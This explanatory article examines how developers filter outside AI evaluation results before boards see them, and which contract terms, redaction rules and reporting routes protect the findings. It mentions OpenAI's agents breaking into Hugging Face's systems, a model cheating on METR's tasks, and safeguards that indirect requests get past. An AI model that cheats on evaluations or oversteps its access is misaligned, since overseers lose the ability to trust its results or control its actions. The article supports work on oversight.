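# Filtering of third-party AI evaluation results before decision-makers see them

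## How evaluation results reach the people who decide

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation that did not build an AI system tests it or reviews the evidence about it. Developers of the most capable models arrange these evaluations mainly to learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers, and whether it does what its developer intended. The results then inform the decision to release the model, hold it back, or add safeguards first. The people who make that decision read a document about the tests, often written by an employee of the company that built the model. They seldom watch the tests or read the logs themselves.

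Three parties take part in an evaluation. The commissioning party arranges it and grants access to the system. This is usually the developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but sometimes a company that deploys someone else's model, or a public agency. The evaluator tests or reviews the system. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent nonprofit evaluator, and SecureBio, also a nonprofit, specialises in what models can do in biology. The governing body makes decisions based on the results, and may be a board of directors, a safety committee, a trust or a regulator.

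Filtering here means any change that the commissioning party makes to an evaluator's results before the governing body sees them. The term is neutral, because no board will read hundreds of transcripts, so somebody has to summarise them, and some details are dangerous to circulate. But little stops a summary from departing from the evaluator's findings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators said that no standards exist for what an evaluation report should include or leave out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, and that outsiders can rarely tell whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding.

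### One result, from transcript to system card

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an evaluator to test a new model on 50 harmful tasks that a criminal might want done. The model gets 4 attempts at each task, or 200 in all, and the evaluator runs the full set of 200 twice.

With safeguards off (no trained refusals or output filters), 60 of the 200 attempts succeed, or 30%. Those successes cover 30 of the 50 tasks, so the model solves 60% of the tasks at least once. With safeguards on, 8 of the 200 attempts succeed, or 4%. Before testing began, the governing body had set a limit of half the tasks solved within four attempts with safeguards off. The model exceeds that limit, but management reports the 4% figure.

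Between the first log and that figure, the result passes through several hands.

| Stage | What it holds in the example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | 400 logs, one for each attempt, with prompt, settings and model version | The evaluator, who picks prompts and settings; the developer, who picks the model version and the access |
| Scores | 60 successes with safeguards off, 8 with safeguards on | The evaluator, who decides what counts as a success and which broken runs to discard |
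| Evaluator's report | 60% of tasks; 30% and 4% of attempts; methods and caveats | The evaluator; the developer, through comments on the draft and sometimes a right of approval |
| Safety team's assessment | The outside figures beside the developer's own tests | The developer's safety team |
| Management summary | "4%" | Executives and the staff who draft for them |
| Governing body's papers | The summary, perhaps with the report attached | Whoever assembles the papers, usually on management's side |
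| System card | A public description of the model's tests and risks at release | The developer |

The two ends of this path are much better documented than its middle. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is unusually open about publication. The company puts summaries of outside evaluations into its system cards and lets evaluators publish more detailed work after it has reviewed and approved that work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The post doesn't describe what OpenAI's board or any safety committee receives. There is a little more information about the safety team's stage. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a paper from an industry body whose members include large developers, describes a risk assessment that internal teams carry out, with outside assessments as a complement. The outside result is therefore one input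 among several, and an employee decides how much space it gets in the assessment.

The system card comes last, too late for a governing body inside the company to use in deciding whether to release the model. A regulator that has no separate way to get evaluation results may have only the card to rely on. NPR found that these cards give "scant" detail on how developers reached their results.

### Reduction, reframing and omission

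The 4% in the example is correct and appears in the evaluator's report. Filtering can distort a result in three ways even when every number is accurate.

Reduction replaces a result with something less informative, such as a range with a single number or a number with the word "low". Suppose management had passed on only the 30% success rate, with a note that safeguards were off. Directors could not have told which side of the 25-task limit the model was on, although the evaluator's report included that information. With four attempts per task, 60 successes could come from as few as 15 tasks, each solved every time, or from all 50. Reduction can also remove uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, while the private version of the same report described a higher factor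 as plausible.

Reframing keeps a figure true but changes its measure, comparison or wording so that it suggests another conclusion. For example, setting "4%" beside a limit of "half" makes the margin look enormous, although the 4% is a share of attempts and the limit is a share of tasks. The 8 successes with safeguards on could have come from anywhere from 2 to 8 tasks, which is 4% to 16% of tasks. That is still well under half, so the change of unit is the smaller problem here.

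The larger part of the filtering here is an omission, which means leaving out a result, a test condition or a whole evaluation. Management left out the run with safeguards off, which is the only run the limit refers to.

A board that has seen only the 4% figure does not know how much that result depends on the safeguards. Management could reasonably reply that customers will use the model with its safeguards on, so 4% is closer to what will happen in the world. But the 4% and 60% figures answer different questions. According to the Frontier Model Forum's paper, developers typically assess risk in two stages. They first ask whether the model has a dangerous capability, and if it crosses a threshold, they ask whether the safeguards hold and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The 60% figure helps answer the question about capability, and the 4% figure the question about safeguards. OpenAI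 has had outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety work both with and without safeguards to assess the underlying capabilities. Both figures matter partly because safeguards fail. According to the Forum, adversarial testing shows that behavioural training often changes a model only shallowly and leaves the harmful capability within reach, and that a safeguard that blocks a direct request may let an indirect one through.

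The need for a short summary doesn't justify leaving out the limit or either test result, since all three fit on two lines: "With safeguards off, the model solved 60% of tasks, above our limit of 50%; with safeguards on, 4% of attempts succeeded."

### When taking something out is legitimate

Redaction is the removal of specified text from a report. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes what evaluation reports should disclose, describes redaction as a simple and well-established way to protect sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the two usual reasons for keeping safety information from the public: some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

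A redaction is legitimate if the reader knows that something is missing and would reach the same conclusion with the missing text restored. If restoring the text would change the conclusion, the redaction is a distortion even when it is marked "redacted", though the mark lets the reader know to ask for more before deciding. An unmarked cut that doesn't affect the conclusion does no harm by itself, but the reader can't distinguish it from one that does.

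Whether it is reasonable to cut material from an evaluation report depends on who will read it, and a cut that is reasonable in a system card may be indefensible in a board paper. Brundage and colleagues would give the full, unredacted report to boards, company executives and in some cases regulators, and summarised or redacted versions to outsiders.

A reader who has only the redacted version of an evaluation cannot tell whether the full one would have changed their mind. Someone who has seen both must judge this for them, and it should not be the person who made the cuts. METR (2026), for example, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, with access to the unredacted text. METR assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their general scope and whether it agreed with the publicly stated reasons for them. It also tried to mark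 where its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on another Anthropic report, METR could also draw on a version containing five passages withheld from the public. Here METR was vouching to the public for a developer's own report, but a board that receives a redacted evaluation could use the same arrangement.

Two cases show how the test behaves under strain.

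In the first case, one of the 50 tasks is a bioweapons item that asks for a step in making a pathogen more dangerous. The developer removes the wording from the board's copy, notes the removal and leaves the score in place. The directors still see a result of 30 of 50 and know that one task description is missing, and few of them could have judged it anyway. The redaction therefore passes, but it would fail if the developer removed the score as well. If the developer left out 11 of the solved tasks as too sensitive to mention, the result would become 19 of 39, just under 49%, and the model would appear to be within its limit. The item may also have been a bad one. In its paper, the Frontier Model Forum asks whether tests of knowledge about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or merely general microbiology. If the board's conclusion depends on the answer, a reviewer with the right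 clearance and training has to read the item and tell the board how good a measure it is.

If the developer prints the task descriptions but blacks out the failure rate as "commercially sensitive", it has been open with the directors that something is missing, but they still cannot compare the rate with the board's limit. Commercial sensitivity is also a weak reason to withhold the rate from a company's own directors, who routinely see confidential business figures. It is a stronger reason with an outside regulator or the public. However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk. The developer could partly solve the problem by withholding the number but stating the comparison: "above the limit;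 exact rate withheld". This reduction hides whether the model missed by one task or by twenty, but the reader still reaches the right conclusion about the limit and knows what is missing.

### Softened findings and missing access

A governing body can also get a misleading picture when the commissioning party has changed nothing. Two such problems are easy to confuse with filtering and need different remedies.

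An evaluator may soften its own findings. In the example, it might write that the model "solved some tasks" with safeguards off, because it hopes to be invited to test the next model. If management forwards that sentence word for word, comparing the summary with the report will reveal no discrepancy. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated and wrote a report. They told readers that they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said that they stood by the findings and that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing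 important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. It is hard to see how anyone outside could measure that effect.

The other problem is an evaluator who never had proper access. If the developer in the example had offered only the version with safeguards on, the evaluator would have found 8 successes in 200 attempts. The board would have received an accurate "4%", but nobody would have measured the figure that the limit calls for. The honest entry for that figure in the board paper would be "not tested". METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, not audits, because it lacked the access for a proper evaluation, everything fell under non-disclosure agreements, and it had neither a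 right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the developers what it found. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version.

Third-party evaluators still get limited access. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the model Astra before its release in 2026 and got four, though under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, at least 20 are often necessary. Readers of the results often can't tell that access was limited. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations, from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each kind of context. The average was 1.25 for the evaluation's scope, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

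### Why the terms of reporting became urgent in 2026

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Later that month, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord does not specify how such reviews should run.

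The terms offered to evaluators fell short of what the companies had promised. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Ten days later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had company hardware and office space at Anthropic, which could demand narrow redactions but could not veto their findings on risk. OpenAI named four outside assessors in November. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's pilot looked much more restrictive than the access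 it had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of the commitment.

Most of this dispute has been about what the public may read. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, says embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight when a developer decides what to do. An evaluator's right to publish does little to inform a board that has already voted based on a one-line summary. An evaluator who wants the board to see the full figures has to ask for that too, preferably before accepting the work.

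## Agreeing who controls the report before testing begins

The best time to settle who may change the report is before testing starts, when neither side knows how the model will do and so neither knows whom a given clause will favour. In the earlier example, a model with its safeguards off solved 30 of 50 harmful tasks, against a limit of 25. Once that figure exists, the two sides will argue over any unsettled clause knowing that it could decide whether anyone else sees the result. The evaluator is then in a weak position, because it has done the work and the developer has the results.

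Most of what developers and evaluators have disclosed about their contracts concerns publication. Publication clauses also matter to governing bodies, because a regulator or the staff who draft a board paper may have only what the company left in after its review.

### What each clause protects and what it lets through

A confidentiality clause, usually in a non-disclosure agreement, lets a developer show outsiders material it would never publish, such as a model's raw reasoning. Developers have legal as well as commercial worries. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company has shared them.

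A broad definition of confidential information can cover results that the evaluator produced itself. In the example, the evaluator counted the successes, but only because the developer had lent it a version of the model without safeguards, so a broad definition would make the count confidential. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it was free to publish the parts of its work that depended only on information that had since become public. A version without safeguards normally never becomes public, so under similar terms the count, which is the one result that the limit refers to, could stay confidential permanently.

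Confidential evidence can also support a conclusion that no reader can check. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's models might be able to complete within six months. For this estimate, it guessed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in house 60 days before release. OpenAI then shared confidential information that made METR more confident in its final ceiling of 20 hours. Readers saw the ceiling but not that information. Withholding it may be reasonable, but readers need to know that it was withheld, and METR told them.

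Evaluators who work inside a company face a further problem because their notes may be stored on the company's laptops. Charnock and colleagues accept limits on taking copies off site but warn that too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine the assessment. One option they list is escrow, in which a third party holds the material.

Evaluators have good reason to welcome a review for factual errors. On 12 November 2025, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was testing, and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR could hardly have discovered this alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, describes a smaller correction. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only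 on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

A clause that lets the developer correct errors in the report fails if "error" can mean anything the developer disagrees with. The developer can use it to point out that the evaluator tested last week's version, but an argument such as "Nobody will ever use the model without safeguards" belongs in a reply under the developer's own name. A review without a deadline is just as bad, since a report that arrives a week after the board has voted can't inform the vote. Charnock and colleagues suggest a time-limited window for corrections.

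A redaction right lets the developer remove specified text from the report. The clearest legitimate use is in security, where describing a hole in the company's monitoring could show others how to exploit it before it is fixed. The broader the right, the more the developer can distort the report. A developer that may remove any non-public information can remove nearly everything that made the evaluation worth doing. Limiting redactions to a closed list of categories is much safer, though a developer could still claim that a high failure rate is "commercially sensitive" because it would hurt sales.

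Under an approval right, the evaluator cannot publish until the developer agrees. This lets the people at the developer who would be accountable for a leak do a final check for one. But the right affects what evaluators write even if the developer never refuses anything, because an evaluator who needs the communications department's approval has a reason to write a draft it will approve. Outsiders may also never learn of a refusal, whereas a marked redaction shows them that something was removed, so they can ask about it.

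An exit clause lets the developer block the findings, but the public still learns that the evaluation took place. The clause appeals to developers because they can try an unfamiliar kind of review and limit the damage if it goes badly. Suppose a developer commissions ten evaluations. Four go badly, and the developer blocks those reports plus a harmless one that it thinks reveals too much. Under a plain approval right, the public sees five good reports and doesn't know there were others. Under an exit clause, it also sees five notices of an evaluation without findings, and a careful reader will suspect that most of those five went badly. The notices may reassure less careful readers, however. Charnock and colleagues warn that a bare statement that a review took place can create a false sense of security.

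Editorial control is the final say over everything else in the report, including which result comes first and what comparison goes beside it. For example, in its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted those attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR printed all three figures and said it considered none of them robust. A developer with editorial control could have kept the 11-hour figure, which follows METR's standard method, and cut the rest of the paragraph without making the remaining text false. A developer can fairly ask for protection against a misleading headline, but it can get that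 by publishing a reply.

Paying evaluators is legitimate in itself, since somebody has to cover staff and computing, and a paid evaluator can work to the developer's timetable. Payment that depends on the findings is plainly corrupting, and ordinary fees can also bias judgement in less obvious ways. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess, and that staff who came from AI companies may still hold shares in them. They also cite research on financial auditing, where such incentives biased findings in management's favour, and the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. The Enron case is a good comparison for an AI evaluator that sells the developer other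 services, but a poor one for METR, whose policy is to take no payment for these assessments.

The possibility of losing future access can put pressure on an evaluator even without a contract clause. A developer has to be free to drop an evaluator that leaks or does poor work, but that also lets it drop one whose report embarrassed it. A contract covering several models over a fixed term would reduce this pressure, because access to the next model would no longer depend on one unfavorable report.

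### What METR has agreed to

METR has disclosed its terms more than once, and they vary a great deal even with the same developer.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR described an informal understanding that the reviewers would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. It said the review had not led it to change any conclusions, takeaways or tone in the last two reports. It also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not treat either evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

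The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had better terms in one respect and worse in another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information, and according to Charnock and colleagues, none of them had to approve the text. But METR acknowledged that the report omitted some supporting context without marking each cut, so readers know something is missing but can't tell where.

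Anthropic wrote its sabotage risk report itself, and METR, as the reviewer, commented on the cuts Anthropic had made.

METR has given the fullest account of the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had originally planned to spend two days there, from the evening of 29 July 2026 to the evening of 31 July. After the investigators raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In a second report they noted gaps, and OpenAI had them in again on 15 and 16 August with a fuller set of transcripts. The practice of showing drafts to the developer helped the evaluators here, because writing down what was missing helped them get it, but they had no stated right to the extra days.

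OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July 2026, and the investigators answered seven agreed questions about it. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. Checking OpenAI's own report on the break-in, which METR did not see before publication, was also out of scope. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, they could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly.

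METR took no money from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate. Such credits are less tempting than a fee because they are hard to use for anything except the investigation, but an evaluator that needs them still relies on the developer to supply them.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could publicly describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other non-public information. In practice, it removed one agent's name and some quantitative detail, including part of the information on transcript length. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published. METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets so that readers could tell them from the agents' own words.

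METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. To cover any they couldn't agree on, METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let METR describe it, METR would have had to change that statement, and readers would have known to be suspicious.

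This safeguard takes little effort and any evaluator can copy it, but it has two limits. It depends on the evaluator's judgement of what is important, and METR had admitted that worries about deterring other developers affected its decisions about redaction. It also covers only conclusions that the investigators reached. The statement does not cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, because that was out of scope from the start, and a developer that sets the scope to its own advantage has less to redact. Apollo Research proposes to organise embedded evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. A list of those claims would at least show readers which ones nobody had tested.

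### The contracts of October 2026

Anthropic's agreement with METR of 15 October 2026 is the strongest of these on paper. It allows narrow redactions but no veto, and according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it fixes the categories for redaction in advance. METR may publicly object to a cut it thinks goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld text. This goes beyond a statement on whether redactions matter, because METR can dispute a cut without waiting for the next report.

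Accounts of the categories differ slightly. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as things METR's staff cannot see, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives much the same list as things Anthropic can redact. The difference matters to anyone copying the arrangement, because only an evaluator who has read the material can let it inform the conclusion and vouch that cutting it from the report was harmless. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details after an internal check when the stakes justify it.

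No one else at METR has access to the team's work either, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but interferes with another safeguard. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who stay at a company for long will grow close to the people they assess, and suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings from time to time. At METR, those colleagues could not check a finding against the evidence because they cannot see the team's work.

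Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is building three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may contest in public. The third tier adds employee-like access. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first, and Anthropic has said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. There is a reasonable case for starting with a small job and building up trust, but it means that SecureBio's future rights depend on the company whose risk report it is now judging. Anthropic could remove the pressure this puts on SecureBio by saying beforehand what would earn wider rights, such as following the security rules,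 and by not considering the content of the review when it decides.

| Arrangement | Developer's power over the text | What readers learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff | That approval was necessary, and that METR changed no conclusions |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, as described by Charnock and colleagues | No approval right for any of the four developers | That some context is gone, without a mark at each cut |
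| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Anthropic redacted its own report | METR's opinion of the redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Redaction of any non-public information beyond broad scope and terms | A statement on whether unmarked cuts mattered |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier), as described by Reuters | Approval right | No public right to contest cuts reported |
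| METR at Anthropic (third tier), as described by Reuters | Narrow redactions, no veto | Any objection METR chooses to make |

### The dispute over independence

Critics start with the conflict of interest evaluators face when they sign contracts with the companies they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member behind two new state laws on AI evaluators, has pointed to this conflict, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

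Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticises the evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that sets standards for the field. He argues that much of the Forum belongs to a small group with shared funders and colleagues and close ties to the industry. His examples include a METR board member who was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum, and the head of the evaluator Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

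His second criticism, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), is of the Forum's December 2025 standard, AEF-1. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar control by one. He imagines an evaluator whose sister, still at the company he is assessing, offers him a job at four times his salary in the middle of the evaluation. The evaluator worries that a lukewarm report will lose him both the job and the next invitation. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the use of future access as leverage. He seems to be right that no list of disclosures could, because telling readers that an evaluator hopes to return doesn't remove the hope.

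METR concedes much of this. It defends the approval arrangement on the grounds that developers should be able to share technical details without having them published, and that trying out the mechanics of outside evaluation is worthwhile even before anyone has built formal oversight.

Shared funders and old jobs show that an evaluator might have a motive to be lenient, but not that it was lenient. METR's assurance that it changed nothing comes from the party whose independence is in question. A contract could provide better evidence than either by requiring the evaluator to lodge its first draft with a third party before the developer sees it. Someone with clearance could later compare that draft with the final report and disclose whether any finding had been weakened. This would still miss anything the evaluator softened before writing the first draft.

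The critics are therefore right about approval-based reports as a form of outside control, and METR has said nearly as much itself. The measurements in these reports can still be correct, so a board can use them as technical advice. But it shouldn't assume that there was no bad news just because a report contains none.

### Three proposed standards

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that embedded evaluators verify a company's safety commitments and report incidents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the developer could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party. It could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of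 pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

The ban on cutting unfavourable findings is the valuable part, but a developer could easily get round it by calling those findings "commercially sensitive", which is a permitted reason for cuts. For the limits to work, someone other than the developer must decide whether a cut fits a permitted category, or the evaluator must at least have the right to object publicly, which METR later obtained.

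The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or give them any reward that depends on the findings. Developers should bring in several evaluation organisations and let them tell others where they disagree with each other and with company staff. Allowing them to disclose disagreements is an underrated protection against filtering, because it is harder to write a summary that gives one agreed figure when two evaluators have published different ones. Evaluators should also be open about their methods, their access and the broader terms of the engagement, which would give readers a chance to learn about an exit clause before it was used. More than 100 people had signed the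 letter when the Forum published it on 18 September, and the number later passed 200, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

Charnock and colleagues propose specific terms along similar lines. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would have editorial control and would state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. A developer that refused a request for information would have to tell the evaluator why. The developer would also publish a response saying which recommendations it accepts and how it will carry them out. Charnock and colleagues consider exit clauses an option that might bring in reluctant developers, but they want guarantees that a developer can't block the findings. They would also protect testing within the agreed scope from legal action, preserve any whistleblowing rights, and provide a way to take serious unresolved concerns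 to the board.

The paper offers, as one of several measures, a cooling-off period before evaluators may take a job at a company they have assessed. This would address part of Bak-Coleman's complaint. US law already imposes such periods in bank supervision and auditing. In AI they would make evaluators harder to recruit, because few people have the skills and fewer would take the work if it closed off the best-paid jobs.

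### Would strict terms drive developers away?

The argument for accepting weak terms is that an evaluation with an approval right is better than none. Outside evaluation is still mostly voluntary, so a developer that fears an embarrassing report can decline, and then nobody outside learns anything. Charnock and colleagues take this risk seriously and say that redaction rights, and even more so exit clauses, could lower the barrier to taking part.

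Four of the largest developers, however, gave METR confidential information for the Frontier Risk Report without a right to approve the report. Anthropic had reportedly wanted strict editorial control but agreed within days to proceed without a veto. Public attention and its chief executive's promise the month before probably helped. A company's first demand in a negotiation is a poor guide to the terms it would ultimately accept.

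This evidence is incomplete because agreements get announced, while an evaluation that never happened because the terms were too strict usually leaves no record. The developers that agreed may also be the ones that expected good results. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about one-off reviews, which developers may be more willing to commission when they expect favourable findings. Anthropic also kept an approval right for its first tier, so even a willing developer doesn't offer its best terms to everyone.

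Whether an evaluator should accept a developer's veto over the report also depends on what the evaluation is for. A private report subject to a veto can do a lot of good if the aim is to find and fix faults. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, it found a bug that left some of them unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than a day, which did not require a right to publish. An evaluation that the developer can suppress is much less useful for telling a regulator or the public whether a model is safe, and it may do harm by lending an outsider's name to a favourable selection of results. An evaluator can reasonably give the developer an approval right over fault-finding work, as long as nobody presents that work as an assessment for regulators or the public of whether the model is safe.

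A developer's threat to walk away will lose force wherever evaluation becomes compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, and signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using independent outside evaluators. In California, a group of experts was due to advise in November on whether to require embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists them among five elements he wants in legislation. But a developer that can't refuse an evaluation can still look for a lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Anthropic has proposed a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, The Decoder reports. Such a system would protect evaluators' future access better than any contract clause, because the developer would no longer decide which evaluators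 return.

### A checklist, most important clause first

An evaluator seldom gets every clause it asks for, so it helps to know which ones to give up. The clauses below are ranked by how much of a result each can keep from readers. Payment ranks low, although it dominates the argument about independence, because readers who know about a fee can still see the report and discount it accordingly.

| Clause | What to ask for | The least to accept |
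|---|---|---|
| Approval right | None | A check for confidential material only, in the contract itself, with a date after which silence counts as consent |
| Exit clause | None | It applies to publication and never to the governing body's copy; a public notice gives the purpose, the dates and the fact that the developer blocked the findings |
| Editorial control | The evaluator has the last word on results, order and wording; the developer may publish a reply | The same for the summary and for every figure that bears on a limit |
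| Redaction | A short closed list of categories, a mark at every cut, and a statement by the evaluator on whether the cuts matter, which the developer cannot edit | Wider categories, if the result against the limit and the evaluator's statement both stay in |
| Confidentiality | The evaluator's own scores are not confidential, and it may describe its access, including what the developer refused | Scores are confidential towards the public but not towards the governing body |
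| Future access | A fixed term that covers several models, with written reasons for ending it early | The right to say publicly that the arrangement has ended |
| Payment | None, or a fixed fee that is due whatever the findings | Disclosure of fees, free credits and other business between the parties |
| Factual-error review | Written comments within ten working days, which the evaluator may reject | A longer period that still ends before the governing body decides |

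In the example, an evaluator that won only the minimum terms in every row could still report "60% of tasks, above the limit of 50%" to the directors, even if the public never saw it. An evaluator that won the ideal terms on payment and future access, but agreed to a full right of approval over every version of the report, could not be sure the directors would see that finding.

Governing bodies can also influence these terms. Before testing starts, a board can tell management that if the company has the right to approve the evaluator's report, the board will give the evaluation no more weight than one of the company's own tests. This gives management its own reason to offer the evaluator better terms.

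## Delivering findings to the governing body directly

A developer that gives up every right to edit an evaluator's report can still decide who reads it. In the running example, the evaluator reported that the model solved 60% of the tasks with safeguards off, above the board's limit of 50%. If the evaluator emails that report only to the developer's safety team, the directors won't see it unless an employee forwards it. The developer and evaluator therefore also need to agree on who receives the report, in what order, and what happens if a recipient ignores it.

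### The routes compared

Charnock and colleagues set out four ways of handling a serious finding: leave it to the developer's ordinary processes, report it to a named senior employee, escalate it to the board or a similar body, or escalate it to a government body. An evaluator can also send the same report to several of these recipients on the same day.

| Who receives the report first | Who can still change what the governing body reads | If the recipient does nothing |
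|---|---|---|
| Management, with no agreed procedure | Everyone who handles the report or drafts the summary | The finding stops there, and the evaluator may never find out |
| A named safety officer | The officer, and anyone the officer answers to | The evaluator has no further step unless the contract provides one |
| The board or its committee | Nobody can change the report itself, but management can frame it with a cover note or slides | The directors can't later claim ignorance, but the evaluator still needs somewhere to go |
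| A regulator | Nobody, if the evaluator sends the report; the developer, if the developer sends it | The company's own board may still not know |
| Management, the board and any regulator on the same day | Nobody, without leaving two versions to compare | Each recipient knows that the others have the report |

Having no agreed procedure can work when the developer wants to hear bad news. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026, which led to a quick fix, appears to have run this way. But METR's public account doesn't describe what would have happened if Anthropic had declined to fix anything.

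When a named officer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, receives the finding, the team whose work the evaluator criticised no longer controls what happens to it. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the officer may have reasons to downplay a finding, or too little influence with senior leadership to get anything expensive done about it.

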